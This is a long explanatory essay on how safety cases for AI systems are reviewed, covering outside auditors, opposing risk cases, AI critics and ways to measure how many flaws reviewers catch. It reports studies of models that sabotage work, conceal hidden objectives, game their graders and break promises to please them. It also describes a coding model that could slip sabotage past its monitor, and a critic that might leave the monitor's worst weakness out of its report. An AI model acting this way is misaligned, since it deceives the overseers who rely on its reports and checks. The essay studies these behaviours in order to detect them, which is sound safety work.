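METR has tried other ways to depend less on a single company. In early 2026 it examined the risk of AI agents escaping control at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. None of the four could block METR's report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), though METR did not design the exercise to hold companies firmly to account. METR has also attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. The company in the coding example most needs this kind of review.

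### Outside auditors by the end of 2026

More companies will soon have outside reviewers. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an agreement with President Trump that included a promise to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 3 December, they and the White House's AI task force set deadlines for four of the agreement's goals. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor its models' safety.

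Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the agreement as nonbinding, and Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026) notes that missing a deadline carries no penalty. On 6 December, Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reported that January dates for control standards and board reviews would follow.

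The companies are therefore due to hire auditors before they have agreed on the standards. An accountant can check a company's books against established rules, but an AI auditor has much less to check a safety argument against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because AI companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, adds that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

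A company could meet the December deadline with an auditor like QinetiQ, which had not read the work behind the Nimrod safety case that carried its name. Whether the new auditors find anything will depend on details the deadline doesn't settle, such as whether they can question staff, see unreleased models and publish what they find. Anthropic has settled some of these details for METR, but the other five companies don't have to do the same.

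### Writing the case that the system is dangerous

All the reviewers described so far start from somebody else's argument, which makes a bad step easier to find than a missing one. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes that evaluators also read a "risk case", a full argument that the AI system is too dangerous. Decision makers would then hear two sides, as a court does. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases themselves "risk cases", but to change how authors think about their own work rather than to give them an opponent.

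In the coding example, an opposing team might argue as follows:

1. The coding model has a reason to sabotage an update, because its training rewarded it for passing tests by any means.
2. It can write sabotage that the monitor misses, because the two models learned from the same data.
3. No engineer will notice, because engineers read only the code that the monitor flags.
4. The update will reach customers within a day, before anyone can withdraw it.

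Each step needs evidence, and the company can write its own defeaters. The third step might be wrong if a separate team inspects every update. But the first and fourth steps involve issues that the company's safety case didn't mention, and a reviewer checking the original three claims might never have thought of them.

The opposing team also has an easier job in one respect, because it needs to find only one route to disaster that holds up, while the company has to show that every serious route is unlikely. Someone asked to explain how a Nimrod would catch fire would have had good reason to look for places where fuel could reach something hot. The people writing the safety case were instead trying to finish a document about an aircraft they already believed was safe. Leveson similarly argues that people asked to show a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and recommends looking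 for evidence that it isn't.

Experiments on dialectical inquiry only weakly support having an opposing team write a risk case, because building a rival plan did no better overall than criticising the original one. A risk case would also be expensive, since the opposing team needs nearly as much access and expertise as the original team. A list of well-chosen defeaters, or specific reasons the safety argument could fail, might provide most of the benefit.

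An opposing team may also exaggerate, as the Team B panel did about the Soviet threat in 1976. Clear rules about evidence would help, because a team that must support every step can't rely on a frightening story. Like any official critic, the team should also be free to report that it looked for a convincing route to disaster and found none. That report would be more reassuring the longer the team had looked and the more it had been able to see.

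## Can AI models do the criticising?

AI models can find many of the errors that researchers plant in scientific papers, and some real errors that the authors missed. There is much less evidence that they can find the unstated assumptions a safety proposal may depend on.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries, and people who read the critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to criticise code. It caught more planted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms.

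### Planted errors in scientific papers

Most recent tests of AI reviewers use scientific papers, which resemble safety proposals in that both contain an argument from evidence to a conclusion. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) took 15 papers on astrophysics and 15 on machine learning, all too recent to be in the AI models' training data. They made three copies of each paper and planted up to four errors in each copy, 357 in total. The errors ranged from a slightly changed decimal to an abstract that contradicted the rest of the paper.

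Three general-purpose models reviewed the copies. Each worked once from a one-sentence request for a referee's report and once from 978 lines of detailed instructions. The table gives the share of planted errors that each model found:

| Model | Astrophysics, short request | Astrophysics, detailed instructions | Machine learning, short request | Machine learning, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
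| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

With the short request, GPT-5.5 found at least five times as many errors as Gemini. A company that says an AI has reviewed its safety case therefore tells readers very little unless it names the model and the instructions. Two smaller models that other researchers had built for reviewing found less than 3 per cent of the errors. One of them had trained on about 79,000 reviews of machine-learning papers, so a model can evidently learn to write like a reviewer without learning to find mistakes.

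AI reviewers also did better when they were required to check something than when checking was optional. Zubeldia and colleagues tested Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run programs and download papers. With detailed instructions, it wrote scripts to check the astrophysics papers' figures and found 91 per cent of the numerical errors, compared with 79 per cent for Claude without tools. But it never downloaded a cited paper, and it found only 27 per cent of the errors in how the astrophysics papers described other work. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, has to read the cited papers and found 47 per cent of those errors. Skepthical did not have this advantage over Claude Code on machine-learning papers, perhaps because the models' training already covered that literature.

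The same applies to the company that wants one AI model to monitor another. An AI critic could read the claim that the monitor caught 97 of 100 sabotage attempts and find nothing wrong. If its instructions required it to read all 100 attempts, it might notice that they use similar tricks.

Reasoning errors seem harder to find than wrong numbers. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a test on 115 papers, each with one planted error that altered a finding, a result or a conclusion. The best AI reviewer, which used a small model, mentioned 27 per cent of the errors. A reviewer built on a model about fifty times larger mentioned 21 per cent.

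A system designed for AAAI, a major AI conference, did better. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, planted 783 flaws in published papers. A model given a single request found 43 per cent of them. The full system, which examined each paper in stages and then criticised its own review, found 64 per cent. It found about three quarters of the flaws in how authors had tested their ideas. This is encouraging for safety cases, since the monitoring plan has a flaw of that kind. The system was weakest on flaws in how authors judged the significance of their work, where it found 45 per cent.

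### Errors that nobody planted

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones authors make. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tests Google's tool on 29 real errors from 26 papers in mathematics and computer science, all of which had led to a correction or retraction. The tool divides a paper into parts, uses more computation on the difficult ones and combines the results. It found 26 of the 29 errors, while the same underlying model found 16 when given a single request.

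This is strong evidence of recall, because the authors had missed these errors. But the errors were already public, so the model's training data may have described some of them. The researchers, most of whom work at Google, also didn't count how many false errors the tool reported in this test.

AI models don't need to find many flaws to match human reviewers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw.

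### False alarms

Zubeldia and colleagues also ran each reviewer on unaltered papers. For most systems, fewer than 10 per cent of the objections were clearly false. But among the stronger systems, 30 per cent of objections to the mathematics were false for astrophysics papers and 67 per cent for machine-learning papers.

Some models report errors in nearly every article they are asked about. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), researchers asked three freely available models whether published articles from eight journals contained "clear errors". One model answered yes for almost every article, and another did so for more than 90 per cent of the articles in six of the journals. Some of those articles probably did contain errors, but an editor can't use such answers to decide which articles to check.

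Running a critic repeatedly raises recall but gives people more objections to read. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists ten objections per run and has a 10 per cent chance of including the critical one. Ten runs produce about 100 objections. If the runs are independent, there is still a 35 per cent chance that the critical one isn't among them (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

### Whether anyone acts on the findings

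Google offered its tool to authors before they submitted papers to two computer science conferences, and 857 of them answered a survey. At ICML, a machine-learning conference, 35 per cent of respondents said the tool had found a problem in their theory that took more than an hour to fix, and 31 per cent had run new experiments because of it. At STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, 12 per cent reported such a problem. Only 56 per cent of STOC respondents and 65 per cent of ICML respondents said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual. Authors who liked the tool may also have been more likely to respond to the survey.

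AAAI provided an AI review for each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review, and gave it to both the authors and the people judging the paper. In Biswas and colleagues' survey, 47 per cent of the reviewers and senior committee members who responded said that the AI had raised a concern a human would have struggled to notice, and 49 per cent said it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 14 per cent said it had changed their view of the paper.

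These surveys asked different questions, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But authors may well be more likely to act on criticism if they get it while they can still change their work. That would be a reason to run an AI critic on a draft safety case, before managers have to approve it.

AI systems can also detect a flaw and fail to report it. In Biswas and colleagues' test, the stage that examined significance identified 53 per cent of the flaws of that type, but the finished review mentioned only 45 per cent. *ProReviewer* also describes errors that appeared in the system's working notes but not in its report. Such omissions are easier to find in an AI system than in a human reviewer, because engineers can read the system's notes.

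### Asking in advance, or comparing many answers

Before a review, a team might ask an AI model which questions the decision depends on. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested whether models can identify such questions for their own forecasts. They define a crux as a question that a model answers differently across separate attempts at the same problem, and whose answer could change the conclusion. Suppose the company asks a model nine times whether its monitor is safe enough. Whether engineers read alerts at weekends is a crux if some answers assume they do, others assume they don't, and the difference could change the conclusion.

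The researchers used forecasts of 59 college basketball games, with nine attempts at each, and of 15 events on the forecasting site Metaculus, with about 30 attempts at each. They made two lists of cruxes for every game or event:

1. They asked a model to predict where the forecasts would disagree, without showing it any of them.
2. They had a model compare the finished forecasts two at a time and list the factual questions on which they took different sides.

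They then took up to 25 questions from each list and grouped those that were essentially the same. If the predictions were good, many groups would contain questions from both lists. To estimate the overlap expected by chance, the researchers kept the groups but randomly reassigned the labels showing which list each question came from. With 25 questions from each list, for example, a group of two would contain one from each about 51 per cent of the time.

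| | Groups containing questions from both lists | Expected from a random shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| 59 basketball games | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| 15 Metaculus events | 39.9% | 70.9% |

The predictions did worse than the shuffle because the predicted and actual disagreements were mostly about different things. Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model predicted that the forecasts would disagree about whether free throws would be decisive. One actual disagreement was about whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. The model had read the scouting reports on which the forecasts were based, so missing information can't explain the basketball result. It might explain part of the Metaculus result, because there the model making the predictions saw only the question.

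Comparing many forecasts revealed far more cruxes than reading one. For the basketball games, comparing five forecasts revealed 61 per cent of the cruxes found with all nine, and comparing seven revealed 83 per cent. The total was still rising at nine, so more forecasts would probably have revealed more.

The study mostly used small models, and larger ones may be better at predicting their own disagreements. Reber and colleagues also didn't test whether the cruxes help people make better decisions.

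A more serious weakness for a safety review is that comparing answers reveals only the points on which they differ. If all nine answers assume that the monitor and the coding model have different blind spots, the comparison won't reveal that assumption. A question that a model suggests in advance might still raise it. The mismatch between the lists is therefore a reason to use both.

### Do premortems work on machines?

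Telling a model to do a premortem has not made its forecasts noticeably more accurate. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 variations of a basic prompt on four models from 2024, using 100 questions. It measured error as the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The models averaged between 0.21 and 0.23. Asking for a premortem improved the score by 0.008, which could easily have been chance, and asking the model to criticise itself improved it by 0.004.

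This is only weak evidence against AI premortems, since a model could list several real dangers and still give about the same probability. The models tested are also old.

In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) came closer to testing whether foresight prevents flaws. They had six models write detailed plans for 100 cooking tasks and ran the plans in a simulated kitchen. Some mistakes stop a plan immediately, such as trying to chop a lettuce that is still in the fridge. Others stay hidden, such as cutting raw chicken and then using the same board for salad. A hidden mistake is irreversible if no later step can fix it.

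In the method that worked best, the model had to predict what each step would change, look for hazards and revise the step before continuing. Unlike a premortem, this method works forwards from each step, but both make the planner think about failure before acting. The average numbers of failures per plan for GPT-5.4 were:

| Method | All failures | Hidden failures | Irreversible failures |
|---|---|---|---|
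| Write the plan normally | 2.86 | 1.11 | 0.55 |
| Write the plan, criticise it once, revise it | 1.62 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Predict and check each step | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Act, get feedback from the kitchen, adjust | 2.04 | 1.98 | 0.76 |

The last row shows a risk of trial and error. Feedback from the kitchen eliminated nearly all the mistakes that stopped a plan, but hidden failures increased because the feedback didn't reveal them and the extra steps created more opportunities for them. A company that fixes its monitoring arrangement only after visible accidents could have the same problem.

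The reduction in hidden failures came from looking for hazards. When GPT-5.4 only tracked the location and state of everything, hidden failures stayed at 1.13 per plan. The effect of self-criticism also depended on the model. Reviewing a finished plan raised Gemini 3 Flash's failures from 2.47 to 3.01, while checking each step helped all six models.

The simulator detects failures by fixed rules, so these results don't depend on a judge's opinion. But the risks of raw chicken are well known, and the models' training data presumably covered them. A safety proposal may have hidden failure modes that nobody has described before.

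AI models seem to criticise plans more usefully when they have a list of past mistakes. In *PreFlect*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a model criticise its plans for research tasks before carrying them out. The model completed 46 per cent of the tasks without this criticism, 50 per cent with general criticism, and 58 per cent when the critic also had a short list of planning errors from earlier tasks, such as failing to check an answer against every condition in the question. The critic found fault with 74 per cent of the plans, but that figure doesn't show how often it was right.

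More elaborate techniques have had mixed results. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave models the facts of 988 cases, including 103 from US accident investigations, with the conclusions removed, and asked for possible explanations or ideas worth testing. They then let the models use techniques borrowed from intelligence analysis, including Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, the method that failed to help British analysts. One model's rating rose by 88 points and another's fell by nearly 60, on a scale where about 360 points separated the best model from the worst. The techniques sometimes led a model to discard too many possibilities.

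Another AI model produced those ratings by comparing answers, without treating the official conclusions as correct. For the accidents, it rated one model's explanations above those from the investigators' own reports. The ratings therefore reflect how good an explanation looked, which is a poor guide to whether it identified the real cause.

### An AI devil's advocate in the meeting

An AI critic can also join a human discussion. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 138 groups of three people tried to choose the best job candidate in a hidden-profile task. In some groups, an AI model summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and played devil's advocate, without knowing the right answer. Of the groups with the AI model, 57 per cent agreed on the right candidate, compared with 33 per cent of those without it.

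That is a large improvement, but the AI did three things at once, so devil's advocacy may have contributed little. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with 281 groups and an AI that acted as a facilitator rather than a critic. People shared more information with the AI facilitator, but neither it nor human facilitators significantly improved decisions. Devil's advocacy may explain the better result in the later experiment, but the tasks and AI models also differed.

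An AI critic may also make it easier for a junior person to disagree. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, one junior member said of the AI's objections, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". But the effect on decisions was subtle, and another junior member doubted the AI was worth the extra mental effort. People may also discount an AI devil's advocate, as they discount a human one, because they know it is objecting on instruction.

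None of these results shows whether groups start to rely on the AI and criticise less themselves. Kim and colleagues cite studies of other kinds of work in which people came to rely too much on AI help, and some respondents to the AAAI survey feared that reviewers would lose their skills. Ellerman warns that an official critic can make everyone else feel excused from criticising, and this could apply to an AI critic too. Researchers could test this by taking the AI away after several meetings and checking whether the group then misses more flaws than a group that never had AI help.

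### Would the critic share the author's blind spots?

AI companies increasingly use their own models to help with research and writing, so the same model could both draft a safety case and criticise it. If the model leaves an assumption out of the draft, it may well overlook that omission in its review.

A second model helps only if it misses different flaws from the first. Suppose two critics each miss 40 per cent of the flaws. If their misses are unrelated, together they will miss only 16 per cent. If they miss exactly the same flaws, together they will still miss 40 per cent.

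There is some evidence that models from different companies have similar weaknesses. The six models in Lu and colleagues' kitchen experiment came from six developers, but all made similar immediate mistakes, most often failing to account for the robot's physical limits, such as what it was already holding. Reber and colleagues found that models predicted the cruxes of their own forecasts at best slightly better than those of another model's. Replacing one model with another would therefore not have helped much.

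The large differences in recall between GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini don't show that their blind spots differ, because every error that Gemini found could be one that GPT-5.5 also found. A better test is whether a mixture of models beats the best single one. Skepthical, which uses models from all three companies, found 71 per cent of the astrophysics errors, compared with 61 per cent for GPT-5.5 with the detailed instructions. But GPT-5.5 reached 69 per cent with a shorter version of those instructions, and on machine-learning papers Skepthical was no better than GPT-5.5 alone. Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the benefit of mixing models from the benefits of the rest of the system.

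Giving the critic information or tools that the author didn't use looks like a better remedy. A program can recalculate a percentage without relying on the author's assumptions, and reading a cited paper can correct a false memory of its findings. In the coding example, a critic from the same company that can look up which data each model learned from has a good chance of finding the shared blind spots, while a critic from another company that reads only the safety case may miss them.

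Adding human reviewers is another way to get critics with different blind spots. The AAAI survey suggests that people and AI systems each notice things the other misses, although it is based on reviewers' impressions rather than a count of errors.

### Would the critic learn to please its graders?

Developers train many AI models by having a person or program grade their answers and reinforcing the ones that score well. A critic trained this way might learn to write what its grader rewards. It may produce false alarms if graders favour long lists of confident objections, or avoid raising a fatal objection if they favour critiques that please the plan's authors.

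Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found that training can make models more responsive to what they think a grader wants. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in its training, none of which had received safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing a task.

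| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. The models weren't reviewing anything, and companies normally safety-train models before release, so these figures don't show how often a released AI critic would behave this way. But Højmark and colleagues argue that ordinary safety training may not solve the problem, because a model whose goal is to please a good grader behaves just like one whose goal is to do what its developers intended, so the two are hard to distinguish during training.

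Developers can reduce the danger by grading critics on something the grader can check. For example, they can reward a critic only for finding planted bugs and penalise it for reporting bugs that don't exist, so that it has to find bugs to please the grader. The critic may still learn to find only the kinds of bugs that people plant. Højmark and colleagues also give examples of models recognising a test and choosing the answer they expected to look good, so a critic might work harder on a planted error than on a real proposal.

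A conflict of interest could make this worse. The strongest critic available to the company might be the coding model or a closely related model, but the coding model is also the one the company fears might commit sabotage. A model trying to avoid being caught would have a reason to leave the monitor's worst weakness out of its critique.

The company can still use such a critic, because engineers can check an objection whatever the model's reasons for raising it. If the objection is that the monitor ignores comments in the code, an engineer can test that in an afternoon. A report that the plan has no serious flaws is much harder to check, and the company shouldn't treat it as evidence of safety until it knows how often the critic misses serious flaws.

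## How can a team tell whether its reviews are finding the flaws?

The number of objections doesn't show how thorough a review was unless the team has a complete list of the proposal's flaws. Suppose a review of the monitoring plan produces 40 objections. The reviewers may have found nearly every flaw, or they may have found 5 of 50 real flaws and raised 35 false alarms. To estimate the share of real flaws that reviewers find (recall), the team can plant flaws and count how many the reviewers catch, or have two groups review the plan separately and compare their lists.

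### Planting flaws

Someone who isn't reviewing the proposal adds errors to a copy of it and keeps a private list of those errors. For the monitoring plan, this organiser might change a figure in the test results or delete the statement that nobody reads alerts at weekends. After the reviewers report, the organiser checks their findings against the list and withdraws the altered copy so that nobody approves it by mistake.

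If reviewers find 6 of 10 seeded flaws, their estimated recall is 60 per cent. But ten flaws is a small sample, so the true figure could easily be much higher or lower:

| Flaws planted | Flaws found | Estimated recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 40 | 24 | 60% | 43% to 75% |
| 100 | 60 | 60% | 50% to 70% |

Nobody could hide 100 errors in one safety case without making it absurd, so a team would have to spread them over many proposals.

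The result also lets the team roughly estimate how many real flaws remain. Suppose the same reviewers find 9 flaws that nobody planted. If they are equally good at finding planted and real flaws, the proposal had about 15 real flaws (9 ÷ 0.6), and they missed about 6. Because recall is uncertain, the total could be from about 10 to 34.

### How many planted errors do peer reviewers find?

Medical researchers have used this method to test peer review. Godlee and colleagues (1998) put eight errors into a paper that the BMJ, a medical journal, was about to publish, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied found two errors on average. *Peer review*, an editorial by Smith (1997) in the same journal, reports that nobody found more than five and 16 per cent found none.

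The researchers tested whether reviewers did better when they didn't know who had written the paper, or when they had to sign their reports. Neither made any difference. One group didn't know it was taking part in a study, and its members did about as well as the rest. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who worries that people try harder when they know they are being tested, though knowing about a study is different from knowing that a paper contains planted errors.

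Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger trial with 607 BMJ reviewers. They randomly assigned the reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught course or no training, and sent everyone the same three papers in turn, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. Reviewers found about 30 per cent of the major errors, averaging 2.58 in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

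Training helped reviewers find only about half an error more per paper, according to Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research. According to a summary on a website run by ASAPbio, a non-profit concerned with scientific publishing, the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection, which is an improvement only if the papers they reject deserve it.

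A safety review team usually has more time than a journal's reviewer, and its members can talk to each other, so it may well find more than 30 per cent of the flaws. But the reviewers in these trials were experts doing a familiar job, and without running the test, a journal editor could not have known how much they missed.

### Choosing flaws that are hard enough

Recall on planted flaws is misleading if those flaws are easier to find than real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The first set of errors was so easy that the AI models found nearly all of them. To make harder ones, Litvak deleted information, such as the sentence explaining how a paper's main measure was calculated.

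The best system found 71 of the 100 errors in the final set, and the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed a statement that the authors had reported all their measures, and none of the systems flagged the possibility that some were unreported.

This matters for safety proposals because a hidden failure mode is also an omission. A team that plants only wrong numbers could measure 90 per cent recall even if its reviewers never notice a missing assumption. It should plant both wrong numbers and omissions, and report recall separately for each. It can also grade the flaws by how subtle they are, as Zubeldia and colleagues did with the errors they planted in scientific papers. The strongest AI reviewers they tested found 57 to 73 per cent of the subtle errors.

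A team that plants flaws to test its reviewers still has to check their other objections individually to learn how many are false alarms. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used 90 planted mistakes to measure the recall of an AI system that looks for mistakes in research papers. The researchers also had to check 316 reported problems by hand to find out how many were real.

### Comparing two reviewers' lists

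A team can also estimate the number of flaws without planting any. Two reviewers examine the proposal separately, and the team counts how many flaws they both found. If the first finds n₁ flaws, the second finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 flaws, the second finds 10, and 6 of these are found by both. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's flaws, which suggests that she finds about half of all flaws. Since she found 10, the total should be about 20. Together the two reviewers found 16 (12 + 10 − 6), so about 4 are still undiscovered.

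Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper about computer-checked mathematics, credits Eick and colleagues with first applying the idea to software inspections. They used it on 13 review sessions, but nobody knew the true number of defects, so they couldn't check whether the estimates were right.

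With such small numbers, the estimate depends heavily on the overlap. If the reviewers had shared 5 flaws instead of 6, the estimated total would be 24, and 7 flaws would remain instead of 4. A common correction, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1, gives 19.4 for the original example, with a 95 per cent interval that reaches about 25. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014), a software engineering paper, recommends at least four inspectors.

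Shared blind spots cause a worse problem. The formula assumes that a flaw one reviewer misses is no harder than any other for the second reviewer to find. Suppose instead that a proposal has 10 easy flaws, which each reviewer has a 90 per cent chance of finding, and 10 hard ones, which each has a 10 per cent chance of finding:

| | Real flaws | Found by each reviewer, on average | Found by both, on average |
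|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Hard | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 8.2 |

The formula gives 10 × 10 / 8.2, or about 12. Together the reviewers have found about 12 flaws, so the team would conclude that almost none are left. But about 8 remain, nearly all of them hard to find. If both reviewers of the monitoring plan assume that the two models have different blind spots, they will both miss the flaw in that assumption, and it won't affect any of the three numbers in the formula.

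False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate, because two reviewers seldom report the same one. If each reviewer in the first example also reported three flaws that weren't real, the estimate would rise from 20 to 32.5. The team should therefore discard false alarms before calculating the estimate. It should then treat the result as a minimum, unless the reviewers divided the work, which would reduce the overlap and inflate the estimate.

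### Two hospital teams and the doses nobody gave

Hospitals use a method called failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team maps a process step by step, lists how each step could fail and scores each failure. In 2009, two teams from different hospitals in the same English health trust separately analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. They agreed on the main steps. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists.

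The two-reviewer formula estimates a total of 147 failures (50 × 50 / 17), of which the teams had found 83. Either team's review would have looked thorough on its own, with 50 failures found, but each team missed two thirds of what the other found.

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) then compared the teams' lists with 22 incidents staff had reported over the previous three years. Thirteen were of kinds the teams had identified. Of the other nine, two involved a doctor prescribing the wrong route for the drug, and seven involved patients not getting a dose.

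Missed doses were the most common kind of reported incident, but neither team had listed them, so comparing the two lists could not have revealed the omission. The reports were already in the trust's database when the teams met, and somebody could have found the problem there. An AI company has similar records, such as logs of past alerts and incidents, and can check a review against them as soon as it ends.

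Two reviews of the same work often have few findings in common. At the clinic for patients on blood-thinning drugs, Potts and colleagues found that one method produced a list of 61 risks in two hours and another produced a list of 72 in six hours. Fewer than half of the risks on each list were also on the other. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) similarly found that human and AI reviewers of the same papers mostly criticised different paragraphs. Low overlap is a good reason to run a second review, but it makes it hard to tell how much either review missed.

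Deciding what counts as a match is also difficult. One of Potts's groups listed "Unaware of patient transport needs", while the other listed a failure to identify patients' special requirements in general. Two researchers who matched the lists independently agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect), and they had to add a category for partial matches. Since the two-reviewer estimate depends on the number of matches, a team should write down its matching rules before it sees the lists.

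### The auditing game

AI researchers can plant a flaw in a model instead of a document. In 2025, Marks and colleagues, working with Anthropic, described an "auditing game" in which one group trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and other groups tried to discover it. The model had learned to get high scores by exploiting flaws in how its trainers graded it, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective.

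Three successes in four attempts is encouraging, but the sample is so small that the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 19 and 99 per cent. Researchers can't easily narrow that range, because expert auditors are scarce and can't play the same game again once they know the answer.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* tested an AI agent on the challenge, which researchers could repeat as often as they liked. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal calculations. It found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess and stopped considering others. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Success depended on searching the training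 data and examining the model's internals. The researchers had also used this challenge to develop the agent, which may have inflated the success rates.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time. The most useful added tool automatically gave the model many varied pieces of text to continue, and raised the success rate to 58 per cent. A simpler version, which left the investigator to choose the text, didn't help. The investigator never used it in two thirds of attempts. Tools for examining the models' internals helped with some models and made results worse with others.

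The investigator could make ten guesses about each model, and the researchers counted a success if any of them was right. The 58 per cent therefore measures recall and doesn't account for false alarms. A company that received ten guesses about its model, nine of them wrong, would still have a lot of work to do to find the right one.

Attempts to plant a flaw can also fail. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller models released with *AuditBench* for reuse. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and far more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. An auditor who finds nothing in the other six may be right, so counting those results as misses would understate recall.

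In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without teaching them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless models, which made it possible to see false alarms. A human auditor had two hours to examine the results of about 2,100 automated test conversations, and classified all five models correctly. Someone guessing at random would do that about 3 per cent of the time.

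The AI agent that ran the conversations exposed only one of the three saboteurs in its overall report and scores. It had flagged clear examples of sabotage by the other two in its notes on individual conversations, but these examples got lost when it summarised thousands of conversations. The human auditor found the examples by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

### A trial that a company could run

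Nobody has compared the main critique methods on safety proposals, but an AI company could do so with the tools described above. It might run the trial like this:

1. Collect some old or invented proposals and plant nine flaws in each, including omissions. Ask experts who won't take part to confirm that the flaws are real. Keep a few proposals without planted flaws.
2. Randomly assign review teams to a premortem, devil's advocacy, a red team or an ordinary review, and give every team the same number of hours.
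3. Rewrite all the findings in a standard format, so that the people scoring them can't tell which method produced them.
4. Have two people independently match the findings to the list of planted flaws, and have experts judge whether the remaining objections are real.
5. Give the findings to people acting as the proposal's authors and record which flaws they fix.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, give a good example of the precautions needed. They planted a flaw in each of 24 models that predict how stroke patients will fare, added 8 clean models, and asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to audit them all. They fixed the scoring rules before training any of the models. Before the first audit, they also found and corrected error messages that could reveal where they had planted the flaws. A document's editing history could also reveal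 planted errors.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. It also reported many other problems, and 60 per cent of those that a program could check failed the check. Most of the failures were real features of the models that were too small to meet Liu and Yang's threshold, but 15 per cent of the checkable reports described something that wasn't there. The company would need a similar threshold for how serious an objection must be to count, because the false alarm rate depends on it.

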